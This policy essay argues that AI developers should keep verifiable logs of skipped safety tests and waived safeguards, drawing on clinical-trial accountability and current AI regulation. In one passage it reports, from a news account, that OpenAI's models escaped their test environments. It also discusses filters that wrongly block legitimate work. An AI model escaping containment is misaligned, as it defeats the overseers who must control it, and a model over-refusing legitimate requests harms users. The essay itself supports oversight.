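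The main objection is that developers may never be able to prove a model safe. As models approach the top scores on existing tests, nearly every result becomes ambiguous, so a rule that treats ambiguous results as dangerous would apply the strictest safeguards to everything. Those safeguards burden users as well as developers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and people who defend computer systems lose time when a filter mistakes them for attackers. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally also applies, since a careful developer that held back after every unclear result could leave the field to less careful ones.

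Both sides are easier to weigh once the cost of the response is clear. Let p be the chance that the model is over the threshold, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of applying them. The safeguards are worth having if

p > C / H

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should apply them unless it is at least 98% sure that the model is below the threshold. If the only option were to cancel the release, at ten times the cost of the safeguards, the developer would need to be only 80% sure to release the model. Nobody knows these figures precisely, but the comparison suggests that developers should bear the burden of proof when a safeguard is already built and cheap to turn on, and that critics need stronger evidence when they ask for a release to be stopped.

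A sensible default would therefore be to apply the existing safeguards as soon as a result is unclear, and to set a further test and a date for finishing it. If the result of that test is also unclear, someone who isn't responsible for the release should decide what happens next. Without a date, a provisional safeguard could stay in place years after the reason for it had gone, and people would resent the default and look for ways around it.

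A developer could most easily get around the default by avoiding an ambiguous result. If it expects an unclear result from a biology trial to trigger expensive safeguards, it could run only a quick quiz that the model is sure to pass, or no test. The default would therefore have to treat a missing or inadequate test the same way as an unclear result.

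## What a decision log would contain and cost

A developer that departs from its own default should leave a record that someone else can check. Keeping such records takes staff time, may expose secrets, and creates evidence that could be used in court. The fifth premise of the case for recording is that this burden is bearable. Whether it is depends on what each entry contains, how many entries a developer has to write, and who reads them.

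### One complete entry

Suppose the March test plan for the invented release included a rule for unclear results, which required the developer to apply its stronger biology safeguards if the biology trial's uncertainty range reached the threshold of 2. The trial finished on May 26 with an estimate of 1.6 and a range from 0.9 to 2.8, so the rule applied. On May 29 the chief executive decided to release the model without those safeguards. A full entry could look like this.

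| Field | Invented entry | What a later reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Step expected, and its source | Apply the stronger biology safeguards if the range reaches 2 (March test plan, rule 4) | Whether the plan contains that rule |
| Decision | Release on June 1 with the ordinary filter only | Whether the model ran that way |
| Date relative to the result | May 29, three days after the result | Whether the result could have influenced the decision |
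| Evidence seen | The trial's estimate and range, and a two-page summary | Whether a later defence relies on evidence nobody had |
| Reason | The stronger safeguards blocked 9% of legitimate biology questions in a pilot, and a larger trial would take until August | Whether the pilot found 9% |
| Dissent | The biology lead wanted the safeguards on until August; the chief executive thought the cost to users too high | Whether anyone objected, and what answer they got |
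| Person responsible | The chief executive | Whom to question |
| Compensating measure | Staff review flagged biology conversations within a day | Whether the reviews took place on time |
| Expiry date | August 31 | Whether the exception ended |
| Condition for reopening | Better prompting raises the score by a fifth, or an outside trial finds that the model doubles novices' progress | Whether either happened, and what the developer did |

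A reader can use the date to judge how suspicious to be. If the chief executive had granted the same exemption in March, the trial's result could not have prompted it.

The evidence field can also protect the chief executive. If outsiders discover in July that the model greatly helps novices, nobody can fairly claim that the chief executive knew this in May.

Of the ten fields, the reason is the easiest to fill with empty phrases, as British companies often did when they explained departures from their governance code. A figure such as 9% is harder to misstate because someone can look up the results of the pilot it refers to. The entry expires on September 1, and by then the developer must have turned the safeguards on, obtained a result that makes them unnecessary, or written a new entry.

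### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has proposed something similar for decisions to continue training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. At the time, OpenAI treated full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level and make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

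The September guidelines cover several fields of the invented entry. The details below come from 卜淑情's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

| Field | Nearest provision in OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Tamper-proof records of what agents did in training, testing and internal use, and enough access for auditors to check the safety case |
| Dissent | Another team member writes a report looking for holes in the case and giving an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond |
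| Person responsible | The research head or vice president, the safety lead and the chief scientist can each veto the run |
| Expiry date | The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time |
| Condition for reopening | The company prepares to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the case |

The dissent report is better than the single line in the invented entry, because someone has the job of finding objections and the team has to answer them. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) also reports that, under the guidelines, the performance reviews of senior staff in charge of a run should hold them accountable for its safety case and any incident. Teams should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. A decision log would benefit from the same tracing,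 because if the August trial found the invented model to be over the threshold, the developer would need to know which other products relied on it.

As 卜淑情 describes them, though, the guidelines call for an argument that a run is safe, not a list of the steps the company left out. A team could write a persuasive safety case without mentioning a test it had dropped, unless the dissenter happened to know about it.

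Westover (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue. Companies would then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This objection applies less to a decision log, because a reader doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe to see that the August trial never finished.

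A log also provides less assurance than a safety case, since a developer could record every omission accurately and still release a dangerous model. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to support the auditing people are discussing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Outsiders can verify an expiry date and a condition for reopening, but these can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing.

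### Which decisions to log

If a developer logs everything, trivial entries can hide serious ones. Suppose a log has 200 entries, three of them serious, and a reviewer has time to read only 20, chosen at random. The chance of missing all three is 73%. If the log had only 12 entries, the reviewer could read them all.

If a developer logs only what it considers important, it can leave out whatever looks bad. One solution is to keep two kinds of record. Staff write a one-line note for every expected step that was skipped, which they can identify by comparing the plan with the completed work. A decision gets a full entry if **the missing step could plausibly have changed who can use the model, what protects it, or when it is released**. Someone outside the release team should apply this rule at the time of the decision. Staff can later expand a note into a full entry, but they should never reduce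 a full entry to a note, because a team that had seen a reassuring score would be tempted to do so.

Any waiver of a required safeguard needs a full entry under this rule because it changes what protects the model. Skipped or shortened evaluations are harder to classify.

Suppose a developer stops running a public biology quiz on which its last three models scored about 97%. It already applies its strongest biology safeguards to the new model and has run a harder test of the same ability. No plausible quiz score would change what the developer does, so a one-line note is enough. If the developer later proposed relaxing those safeguards, the quiz might matter again, and the developer would have to expand the note into a full entry.

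Now take the hacking evaluation described earlier, with 40 tasks and ten attempts at each, which a model passes by solving fewer than 12. Computing time is short, so the team cuts the attempts from ten to eight. This looks even more trivial than dropping a whole test. But suppose the model succeeds at each task in 4% of attempts. The number of tasks it should solve on average is

40 × (1 − 0.96^10) = 13.4 with ten attempts

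40 × (1 − 0.96^8) = 11.1 with eight attempts

The cut would typically turn a fail into a pass, so this decision needs a full entry. The team could avoid writing one by lowering the pass mark to match, but only if it did so before seeing any scores and amended the plan openly.

The rule still depends on someone's view of what is plausible. If two people who know the test disagree, the easiest way to settle the disagreement is to write the entry.

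### Staff time and flexibility

Clinical trials give a rough idea of the hours involved. When the US health department tightened its rules on trial registration in 2016, it estimated that registering a trial takes about eight hours and submitting the results about 40. At $100 an hour, that comes to $4,800. Each of the heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied cost more than $500,000 a year, so registering and submitting results would have added less than 1% to one year's cost. Later corrections and updates take more time, but the total would still be a small share of a trial's cost.

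Suppose an AI release produces 60 one-line notes at five minutes each and 12 full entries at four hours each, including time for one person to object and another to reply. The total is 53 hours, a little more than one person's working week. These figures are guesses, but staff time would be a serious reason not to keep a log only if they were far too low.

Paperwork can fail even when it requires few resources. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists for AI evaluations are mentally demanding, duplicate work across teams, and scatter information across separate records. They add that evaluators have not widely adopted such forms. They therefore fill most of their own database automatically from existing sources. They also leave out decisions made before or during a test, because asking evaluators to enter unpublished information would recreate the same obstacle.

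Software could fill in the model version, scores, filter settings and dates in a decision log, because the developer's own systems already hold them. Staff would have to write only the reason for the decision, any dissent and the condition for reopening it, which they can't copy from a system card. If the developer then published the entries as part of its system card, nobody would have to write the same explanation twice.

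A log also reduces flexibility somewhat, though less than a binding plan does. The developer may still skip any test its rules allow it to skip, and in an emergency staff could act first and write the entry within two working days, marked as late. OpenAI's vetoes are much more restrictive, because any one of several executives can stop a run. A log reduces flexibility mainly by requiring someone to sign for each shortcut. Some managers will refuse reasonable shortcuts to avoid signing for them, so a log with no exceptions may reflect this reluctance rather than good practice.

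### Proving that a file has not changed

Readers can trust an old entry only if the company couldn't have rewritten it. A company can prove that a confidential file is unchanged by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a hash of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone with the file can quickly compute its hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash or to create two files with the same hash.

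For the invented developer's test plan, the process would work like this:

1. Staff finish the plan in March and add a long random number at the end. Without this, an outsider who knew the standard wording could try one pass mark after another until the hash matched.
2. They compute the hash of the whole file.
3. They publish the hash somewhere the company can't backdate, such as a newspaper or a registry that someone else runs.
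4. The plan itself stays confidential during testing.
5. After the release, the company gives the plan, including the random number, to a regulator.
6. The regulator computes the hash and compares it with the one from March. If they match, the plan existed in exactly this form when the company published the hash.

The same method can protect the whole log. If each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, changing any entry also changes the hash of every later entry. The company then needs to publish only the latest hash once a month. If it rewrote an April entry in July, the log would no longer match the hashes it published in May and June.

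Publishing a hash doesn't prove that the company filed only one plan. It could publish the hashes of three plans, with pass marks of 10, 14 and 18, and later reveal whichever one the model had passed. To prevent this, the company would have to number each plan, link it to a particular model and register it in a single public list, and readers would have to disregard any plan that wasn't on the list. Hashes also can't show that an entry is true, that the company had not already run the test, or that it logged every decision, since an omission that nobody wrote down leaves no gap in the chain.

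The hash of a report also doesn't show which model the company tested. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026), Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, stresses that outsiders can't confirm that a safety report describes the system people are using, or that the test transcripts are complete. Tang contrasts this with proprietary operating systems, where each component now normally has its own hash. An AI developer could add the hash of the tested model's weights to each entry, and an inspector with access to the company's servers could compare it with the hash of the model running there.

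### Three levels of disclosure

A full entry contains names, test results and sometimes a description of a weakness, so not everyone should see the same version.

| Level | Readers | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Safety staff and the board's safety committee | Every note and full entry, with names |
| Regulator or reviewer | A public authority, or an outside assessor bound by confidentiality | Every note and full entry, with the supporting evidence |
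| Public | Anyone | The step, the decision, the date, a short reason, the job title of the person responsible, the expiry date, and the monthly hash |

OpenAI's guidelines use all three levels for its safety documents. According to 卜淑情, internal oversight bodies see the safety case and auditors can verify it, while the public gets the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

The middle level lets someone check the public summary against the full record. This fits the approach that *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes for California's SB 53, in which companies choose and disclose their safety practices and public bodies can verify their claims. Outside assessors could also check the summary. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with protocols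 for on-site work, disputes, discussions with employees, and publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. A reviewer who receives only the log's entries can check their accuracy, but one with an employee's access can also look for decisions that nobody entered.

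Publishing an entry too soon could be dangerous. The entry in the table would tell an attacker that the stronger biology safeguards were off until August 31. The developer could send it to the regulator immediately and publish it when the safeguards came on. This delay also needs an end date, or a company could keep an embarrassing decision secret for years by calling it sensitive.

If some details must stay secret permanently, the developer can hash each field separately, with a different random number for each, and then hash the list of ten hashes. It can later publish nine fields and only the hash of the tenth. Readers can confirm that the nine are unchanged and that the developer fixed the tenth at the same time, without learning what the tenth contains.

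### Lawsuits

A log also creates written evidence that a particular person knew about a risk and went ahead. If someone used the invented model to make a pathogen in July, the victims' lawyers would want the May 29 entry. A US court can generally order a company to hand over relevant internal records. California can also fine a large developer for violating its own framework, and an honest entry might document the violation.

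Even without a log, a company still has emails that may record warnings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives by email months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Such emails can prove that somebody gave a warning, but they may not show whether executives had a good answer or added other protections. A company that made a defensible decision would therefore be better off with a full log entry.

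US law protects some safety records so that people will keep writing them. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send their analyses of medical errors to approved patient safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't get those analyses, although they can get their own medical records. People suing for damages after an aviation accident can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about its cause as evidence. Pilots who report a violation to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but only if the violation was inadvertent.

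That last condition limits the comparison. Protection like the pilots' could cover an oversight, such as Anthropic's missing filters on contractor traffic, but a decision log records deliberate choices. Protecting those choices from every legal consequence would let a developer gain immunity just by logging them.

A narrower protection, modelled on the hospital law, would be easier to defend. Courts could keep dissent and internal debate out of lawsuits while leaving the facts available, including what the developer left out, when it did so, and the test results. The protection would apply only to entries written at the time of the decision. It would still deprive some victims of useful evidence, so legislators would have to decide whether more candid records were worth that loss.

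Openness may also cost less in court than companies expect. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Over the following years, the rate of new legal claims fell by about a third, though other changes may have contributed, since claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. A hospital can settle with one patient at a time, but a dangerous AI model could harm thousands of people at once. Legal exposure is therefore a more serious threat to the fifth premise than staff time, and a better form wouldn't remove it.

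### Candour and spoken decisions

People may write less honestly when they expect a hostile reader, who could be their employer rather than a lawyer. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired wrote that the company's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their account, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. It still points to a weakness in the dissent field, which asks employees to record disagreement with someone who can fire them.

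OpenAI's dissent report is a partial remedy, since someone assigned to find objections risks less by raising them. Other employees could enter an objection under a job title, or give it directly to an outside reviewer if their team is so small that a title would identify them.

Managers could also avoid the log by making decisions in conversation. For safeguards, software can make this difficult by keeping a filter on until someone provides a log entry number. For evaluations, the developer can require a check before release that every planned test has either a result or an entry number. The head of testing could still drop the hacking evaluation in an unrecorded conversation in April, but the check would reveal the missing result before June 1, and someone would have to explain it.

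These controls can make someone write an entry, but they can't ensure that it gives the real reason. The chief executive might cite the 9% of blocked questions when the actual concern was a competitor's launch the following week. Only the people who took part in the discussion would know, so a reviewer needs to interview staff as well as read the log.

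## Who reads the record and what follows

The sixth premise of the case for recording is that somebody reads the record and can act on it. The hypothetical developer could fill in every field of its log truthfully and publish the hash each month without anyone ever asking about the log. The best evidence on this premise comes from medicine, where researchers have checked thousands of public records and tracked what happened when they found a breach.

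### The parts of accountability

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to show whether a given official or organisation is accountable at all. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he breaks accountability into the parts listed below. The "actor" is the decision-maker, and the "forum" is the person or body the actor answers to. A decision log supplies only some of the parts.

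| Part | What a log supplies | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The person responsible for the decision | Authority to make that person answer |
| Forum | Nothing | A particular reader with a reason to look |
| Duty to explain | Nothing, if the log is voluntary | A law, contract or policy that requires entries |
| Explanation | The reason, the evidence and any dissent | A check that the stated reason was the real one |
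| Questions | Specific points to ask about | A right to answers |
| Judgement | The expected step, to compare with what happened | Expertise, and a view of what counts as a good reason |
| Consequences | Evidence | Power to fine, block or dismiss, or publicity that does damage |

Bovens argues that transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing information does not mean that any particular forum will examine it. A log on a public website could therefore be fully transparent without anyone being held to account.

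Scholars disagree about whether consequences are essential to accountability. Some think it is enough for an actor to report, justify and debate its conduct. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never used, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He also counts informal consequences, such as bad publicity that ruins a politician's career, and consequences imposed by somebody other than the forum. Many audit offices can expose waste but can't stop it, and rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister. An outside assessor with no power over an AI developer could play a similar role if a regulator, a board or large customers acted on its findings.

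### When having to justify a decision improves it

A log might also improve decisions before anyone reads it, because people who expect questions may decide more carefully. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and found that this happens only under fairly specific conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in how they reached the decision than in how it turned out, and have a legitimate reason for asking. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

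In an experiment reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) found support for three predicted responses to accountability. People who knew what their audience thought, and had not yet taken a position, moved towards the audience's view. Those who did not know considered the issue from more sides. People who had already committed themselves mostly defended what they had said.

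The invented chief executive had planned the June 1 release for months before granting the exception on May 29. An entry written that evening would probably have been a defence of the plan. The log would have a better chance of changing the decision if the chief executive had to draft the entry before deciding and discuss it with a reviewer whose opinion was hard to predict. Rotating reviewers would help, since staff soon learn what a permanent reviewer likes to read.

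Logs also seem to have the advantage of recording how people reached a decision. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, summarise experiments in which people who had to justify their reasoning estimated probabilities better than people judged on results, and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project. But in most of these experiments the participants did not know which methods their evaluators approved of, so they had to think broadly. Employees of a company with a written safety framework know which justifications are acceptable. The experimenters may also have shown more respect to the people who explained their reasoning, since they typically interviewed them and only scored the others.

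Evidence from outside the usual laboratory setting is less encouraging. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would accept over the most accurate information. A safety team that answers to a product manager could likewise emphasise what the manager will accept, without saying anything false.

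Judging people by results also has problems. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, which hurt the company. Tetlock and Mellers, who were writing about intelligence analysts, also warn that accountability for process can become a ritual in which analysts spend their effort on looking rigorous. They see a case for combining the two kinds of accountability. A reviewer of the invented log could do this by asking whether the stated reason was sound in May and whether the pilot's figure of 9% blocked questions held up later.

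### COMPare and the letters to five journals

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals would correct the record when someone else checked it. It examined every clinical trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five were on CONSORT's list of endorsing journals, so their articles should have disclosed any change to the planned outcomes. The team compared each article with a protocol from before the trial began or, if none was available, with the registry entry. It did not count disclosed changes as errors.

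Of 67 trials, 58 had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. The team wrote to the journal about each of these trials, within the journal's deadline and without speculating about motives. It then tracked the letters for a year.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published | Primary outcomes reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 | 5 | 44% |
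| BMJ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| JAMA | 13 | 11 | 0 | 82% |
| The Lancet | 24 | 20 | 16 | 71% |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 20 | 0 | 96% |

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, or 40%. The BMJ published both letters it received only as online comments, but it also issued a formal correction to one trial. Letters to The Lancet took an average of 150 days to appear.

The count of 58 overstates the problems with the trials. They correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and many of the discrepancies involved measurements unlikely to change how doctors treated patients. The journal with the best record on primary outcomes rejected every letter, while the one with the worst record published all of them. The numbers for the BMJ are very small, but a journal's openness to criticism is a poor guide to the accuracy of its articles.

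The editors' replies are more revealing than the counts. The New England Journal of Medicine denied ever requiring authors to comply with CONSORT, and said any interested reader could compare the article with the plan, which took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. JAMA's editors thought errors in registry entries were more a matter for those running the registries. The Lancet left the authors to reply. The editors at Annals wrote that prespecification was "not an altar at which to worship" and that they had found nothing that would change how readers should interpret the trials.

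Some of these objections had merit. Registry entries can be vague or out of date, and for one trial the team found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. The team also made errors, though only two known mistakes among 756 discrepancies. But CONSORT allows changes, so in most cases a sentence or two in the article explaining the change would have dealt with the complaint, and the editors could have asked for it.

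In a second COMPare paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed how research teams responded to the 23 published letters. Twenty teams replied, and the COMPare team considered something in nearly every reply inaccurate or problematic. Several teams pointed out how hard trials are to run, or said they had not meant to manipulate anything. One said it had finalised its outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. By Evans's tests, a change made at that stage is far less suspicious, but the article should still have mentioned it. The people who classified the replies had also written the letters, so they were hardly neutral, although they put the correspondence online for others to judge.

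Tetlock's experiments would predict defensive answers from people who had already published their results. The editors were in much the same position, since they had accepted the articles that the letters criticised. If an AI developer's safety committee approves a release and then hears complaints about a test the developer skipped, it will be judging its own decision too. Such complaints should go to somebody who had no part in the approval.

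### The legal duty to post results

US law gives trial sponsors a duty that is much easier to check. For most trials beyond the earliest stage, they must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, unless they qualify for a delay. A computer can find every trial whose results are late, so no expert has to compare documents. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

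Congress passed the law in 2007, but arguments over which trials it covered continued until new rules took effect in 2017. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined all 4,209 trials whose results had fallen due under those rules by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of the trials and had met the deadline for 40.9%. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018. Fines of $10,000 a day for each of the 1,523 trials without results would have totaled more than $15 million a day.

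The deadline did have some effect. Sponsors submitted many more results as it approached, and the median delay was 424 days, only 59 days over the limit. After adjustment for differences between trials, companies' odds of complying were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government complied in 31.4% of its trials. Sponsors that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few, probably because they had staff to handle reporting.

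DeVito and colleagues think the main reason for poor compliance was probably that regulators did not enforce the law. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Over the next three years it sent only a handful more and fined nobody. Most sponsors that received a preliminary warning letter from the FDA then submitted their results, which suggests that a credible threat would often have been enough.

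Europe had a similar rule and similar compliance. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, looked at 7,274 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for about half of them. Companies had posted results for 68% of their trials, and universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors for 11%. The researchers also built a website that ranks sponsors by compliance. In January 2019 a committee of the British parliament, which had no power to issue fines, wrote to universities about their missing results and warned that it might summon the leaders of those that failed to improve to answer questions in public. Many universities posted overdue results in the following months.

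### Why researchers obeyed one rule and ignored another

Researchers responded much faster to the medical journals' registration rule. Between May and October 2005, as the rule took effect, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from about 13,000 to about 23,000. A researcher who wanted to publish in a leading journal needed a registration number, and an editor could see at once if it was missing, so the journals did not have to investigate or sue anybody.

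The same editors achieved much less with CONSORT. A switched outcome takes hours to find, and the editors often didn't want to look. The duty to post results is as easy to check as registration, but a sponsor that ignored it could still sell its drug, and its researchers could still publish.

Even the registration rule had limits. Pellat and colleagues found that almost half of a later sample of cancer trials had registered late. Editors checked that a trial had a registration number more reliably than they checked the registration date. People seem to comply best with a duty when somebody can spot a breach quickly and withhold something they want until they fix it.

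What an AI developer wants is usually to release its model. The check proposed earlier, which blocks release until every planned test has a result or a log entry, has both features. But it happens only if the developer chooses to run it, so it matters a lot which outsiders could require it.

### Who can see an AI developer's omissions

As of December 2026, several bodies could learn that a developer had left out a safety step, but they differ greatly in what they see and what they can do next.

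| Forum | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Model Reports with almost no redactions, and whatever else it requests | Seek fines, demand mitigations, restrict or recall a model |
| California's attorney general | Public reports, and what employees or investigations reveal | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's regulators, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
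| Anthropic's board and trust | Full Risk Reports and summaries of staff complaints | Question executives; the trust can require an outside review |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Risk Reports with few redactions | Publish their disagreements |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | What their agreements let them examine on site | Report and publish under agreed procedures |

Members of the public see only what these bodies and the developers publish. They can criticise a company or stop buying from it, but they have no right to an answer.

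### The EU AI Office

The AI Office comes closest to Bovens's full definition. Its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models date from August 2, 2026. The Commission, which the Office is part of, can fine a developer for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model.

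The last ground for a fine matters most for decisions not to act. A Model Report does not have to name a test the developer planned but dropped, so the AI Office could read the hypothetical developer's report without suspecting that the head of testing had cancelled the hacking evaluation. If the developer kept a log, the AI Office could ask for every entry about the model. Leaving out the April entry on the cancellation would then be an offence, even if cancelling the evaluation was not.

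Whether a fine deters anyone depends on its size and on how likely it is. If a developer gains G by skipping a step, and expects a fine of F with probability q, the fine outweighs the gain only when

q × F > G

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion would gain $20 million in earlier sales by skipping a three-week evaluation. The largest possible EU fine would be $1.5 billion, so a 1.4% chance of it would make skipping the evaluation a loss on average. A $1 million fine would not outweigh the gain even if it were certain. But the FDA's experience shows that a large fine deters little when the chance of it is close to zero. The AI Office's powers are only four months old, so it is too early to tell what developers should expect.

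The AI Office does not approve models before release, so it can't withhold approval the way a journal editor can reject a paper. It must also keep trade secrets confidential, so outsiders may never learn that it questioned a developer about a skipped test, or whether the answer satisfied it.

### California, New York and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and only the attorney general can enforce its penalties. A large developer can be liable for breaking its own published framework, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has followed that framework. The second rule would apply if the invented developer announced that it filters all customer traffic while exempting one large customer. It would do little about the dropped hacking evaluation if the system card omitted it.

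The law also makes the state's Office of Emergency Services a second reader. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, and large developers regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. A skipped test is not an incident, so the office would learn of it only if something went wrong or a summary included it.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The shorter deadline means incidents are reported sooner, but it doesn't help anyone discover a choice that has not yet caused an incident.

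Employees are therefore the most likely source of information about an omission that no report mentions. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In the invented company, the protection against punishment would cover a tester who objected to the cancelled hacking evaluation, but it might not cover the account manager who knew that a customer's filter was off.

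A tester might also doubt that a cancelled test amounts to a catastrophic danger, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the framework required the test, the tester could report a violation instead, without having to prove any danger. A vague framework makes a violation harder to show, for whistleblowers as well as regulators.

The EU's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a confidential channel for reports. A log would make such reports easier to act on. An employee could tell the AI Office that an entry was false or missing, without copying confidential files, and the AI Office could request the log and check. Legal protection does not remove every fear, as the account by OpenAI's dismissed safety staff shows, but it gives employees an alternative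 to going to the press.

### Anthropic's internal and outside reviewers

Anthropic's own policy includes more of these arrangements than the law requires. Staff can anonymously report possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy and choose who receives the report. This choice matters because the officer who oversees the policy also approves releases. The other possible recipients include at least one executive who does not report to that officer, and a board member can receive complaints about the officer. The company promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them, and update the board every quarter.

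If an investigation confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board. It may also tell the public, but isn't required to. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something would break the policy, which could bring out doubts that nobody would raise in a formal complaint.

The board shares this role with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to require an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewer. If the trust does not require one, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information important for judging the risk. For most omissions, an outside review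 therefore happens only if Anthropic or the trust chooses to have one.

The rules for the review are fairly strong. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. Their copy of the report is redacted only for legal reasons, and they assess whether the redactions in the public version were justified. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic also discloses each redaction in the public version, so readers at least know where something is missing, and tries to give a brief reason for it.

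Reviewers can't delay a model. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time the model may already be in use. When METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research, it could publish that judgement, but only Anthropic's executives, board and trust could make the company act on it.

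About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This could reveal that a report came out late or left out a deviation. The policy limits the check to procedure, so it would not cover whether the company was right to skip a test. That limit makes the check cheaper and less open to dispute, but a company could make bad decisions and still pass every year if it documented them correctly. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

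### Embedded assessors and audits

OpenAI's embedded assessors can talk to employees on site, so they can look for decisions that nobody logged. Their only sanction is to report what they find, so the agreed procedures for publication and disputes matter more than the number of assessors on site. If OpenAI could delay an awkward finding until after a release, the assessors would know about the omission but could do nothing about it in time.

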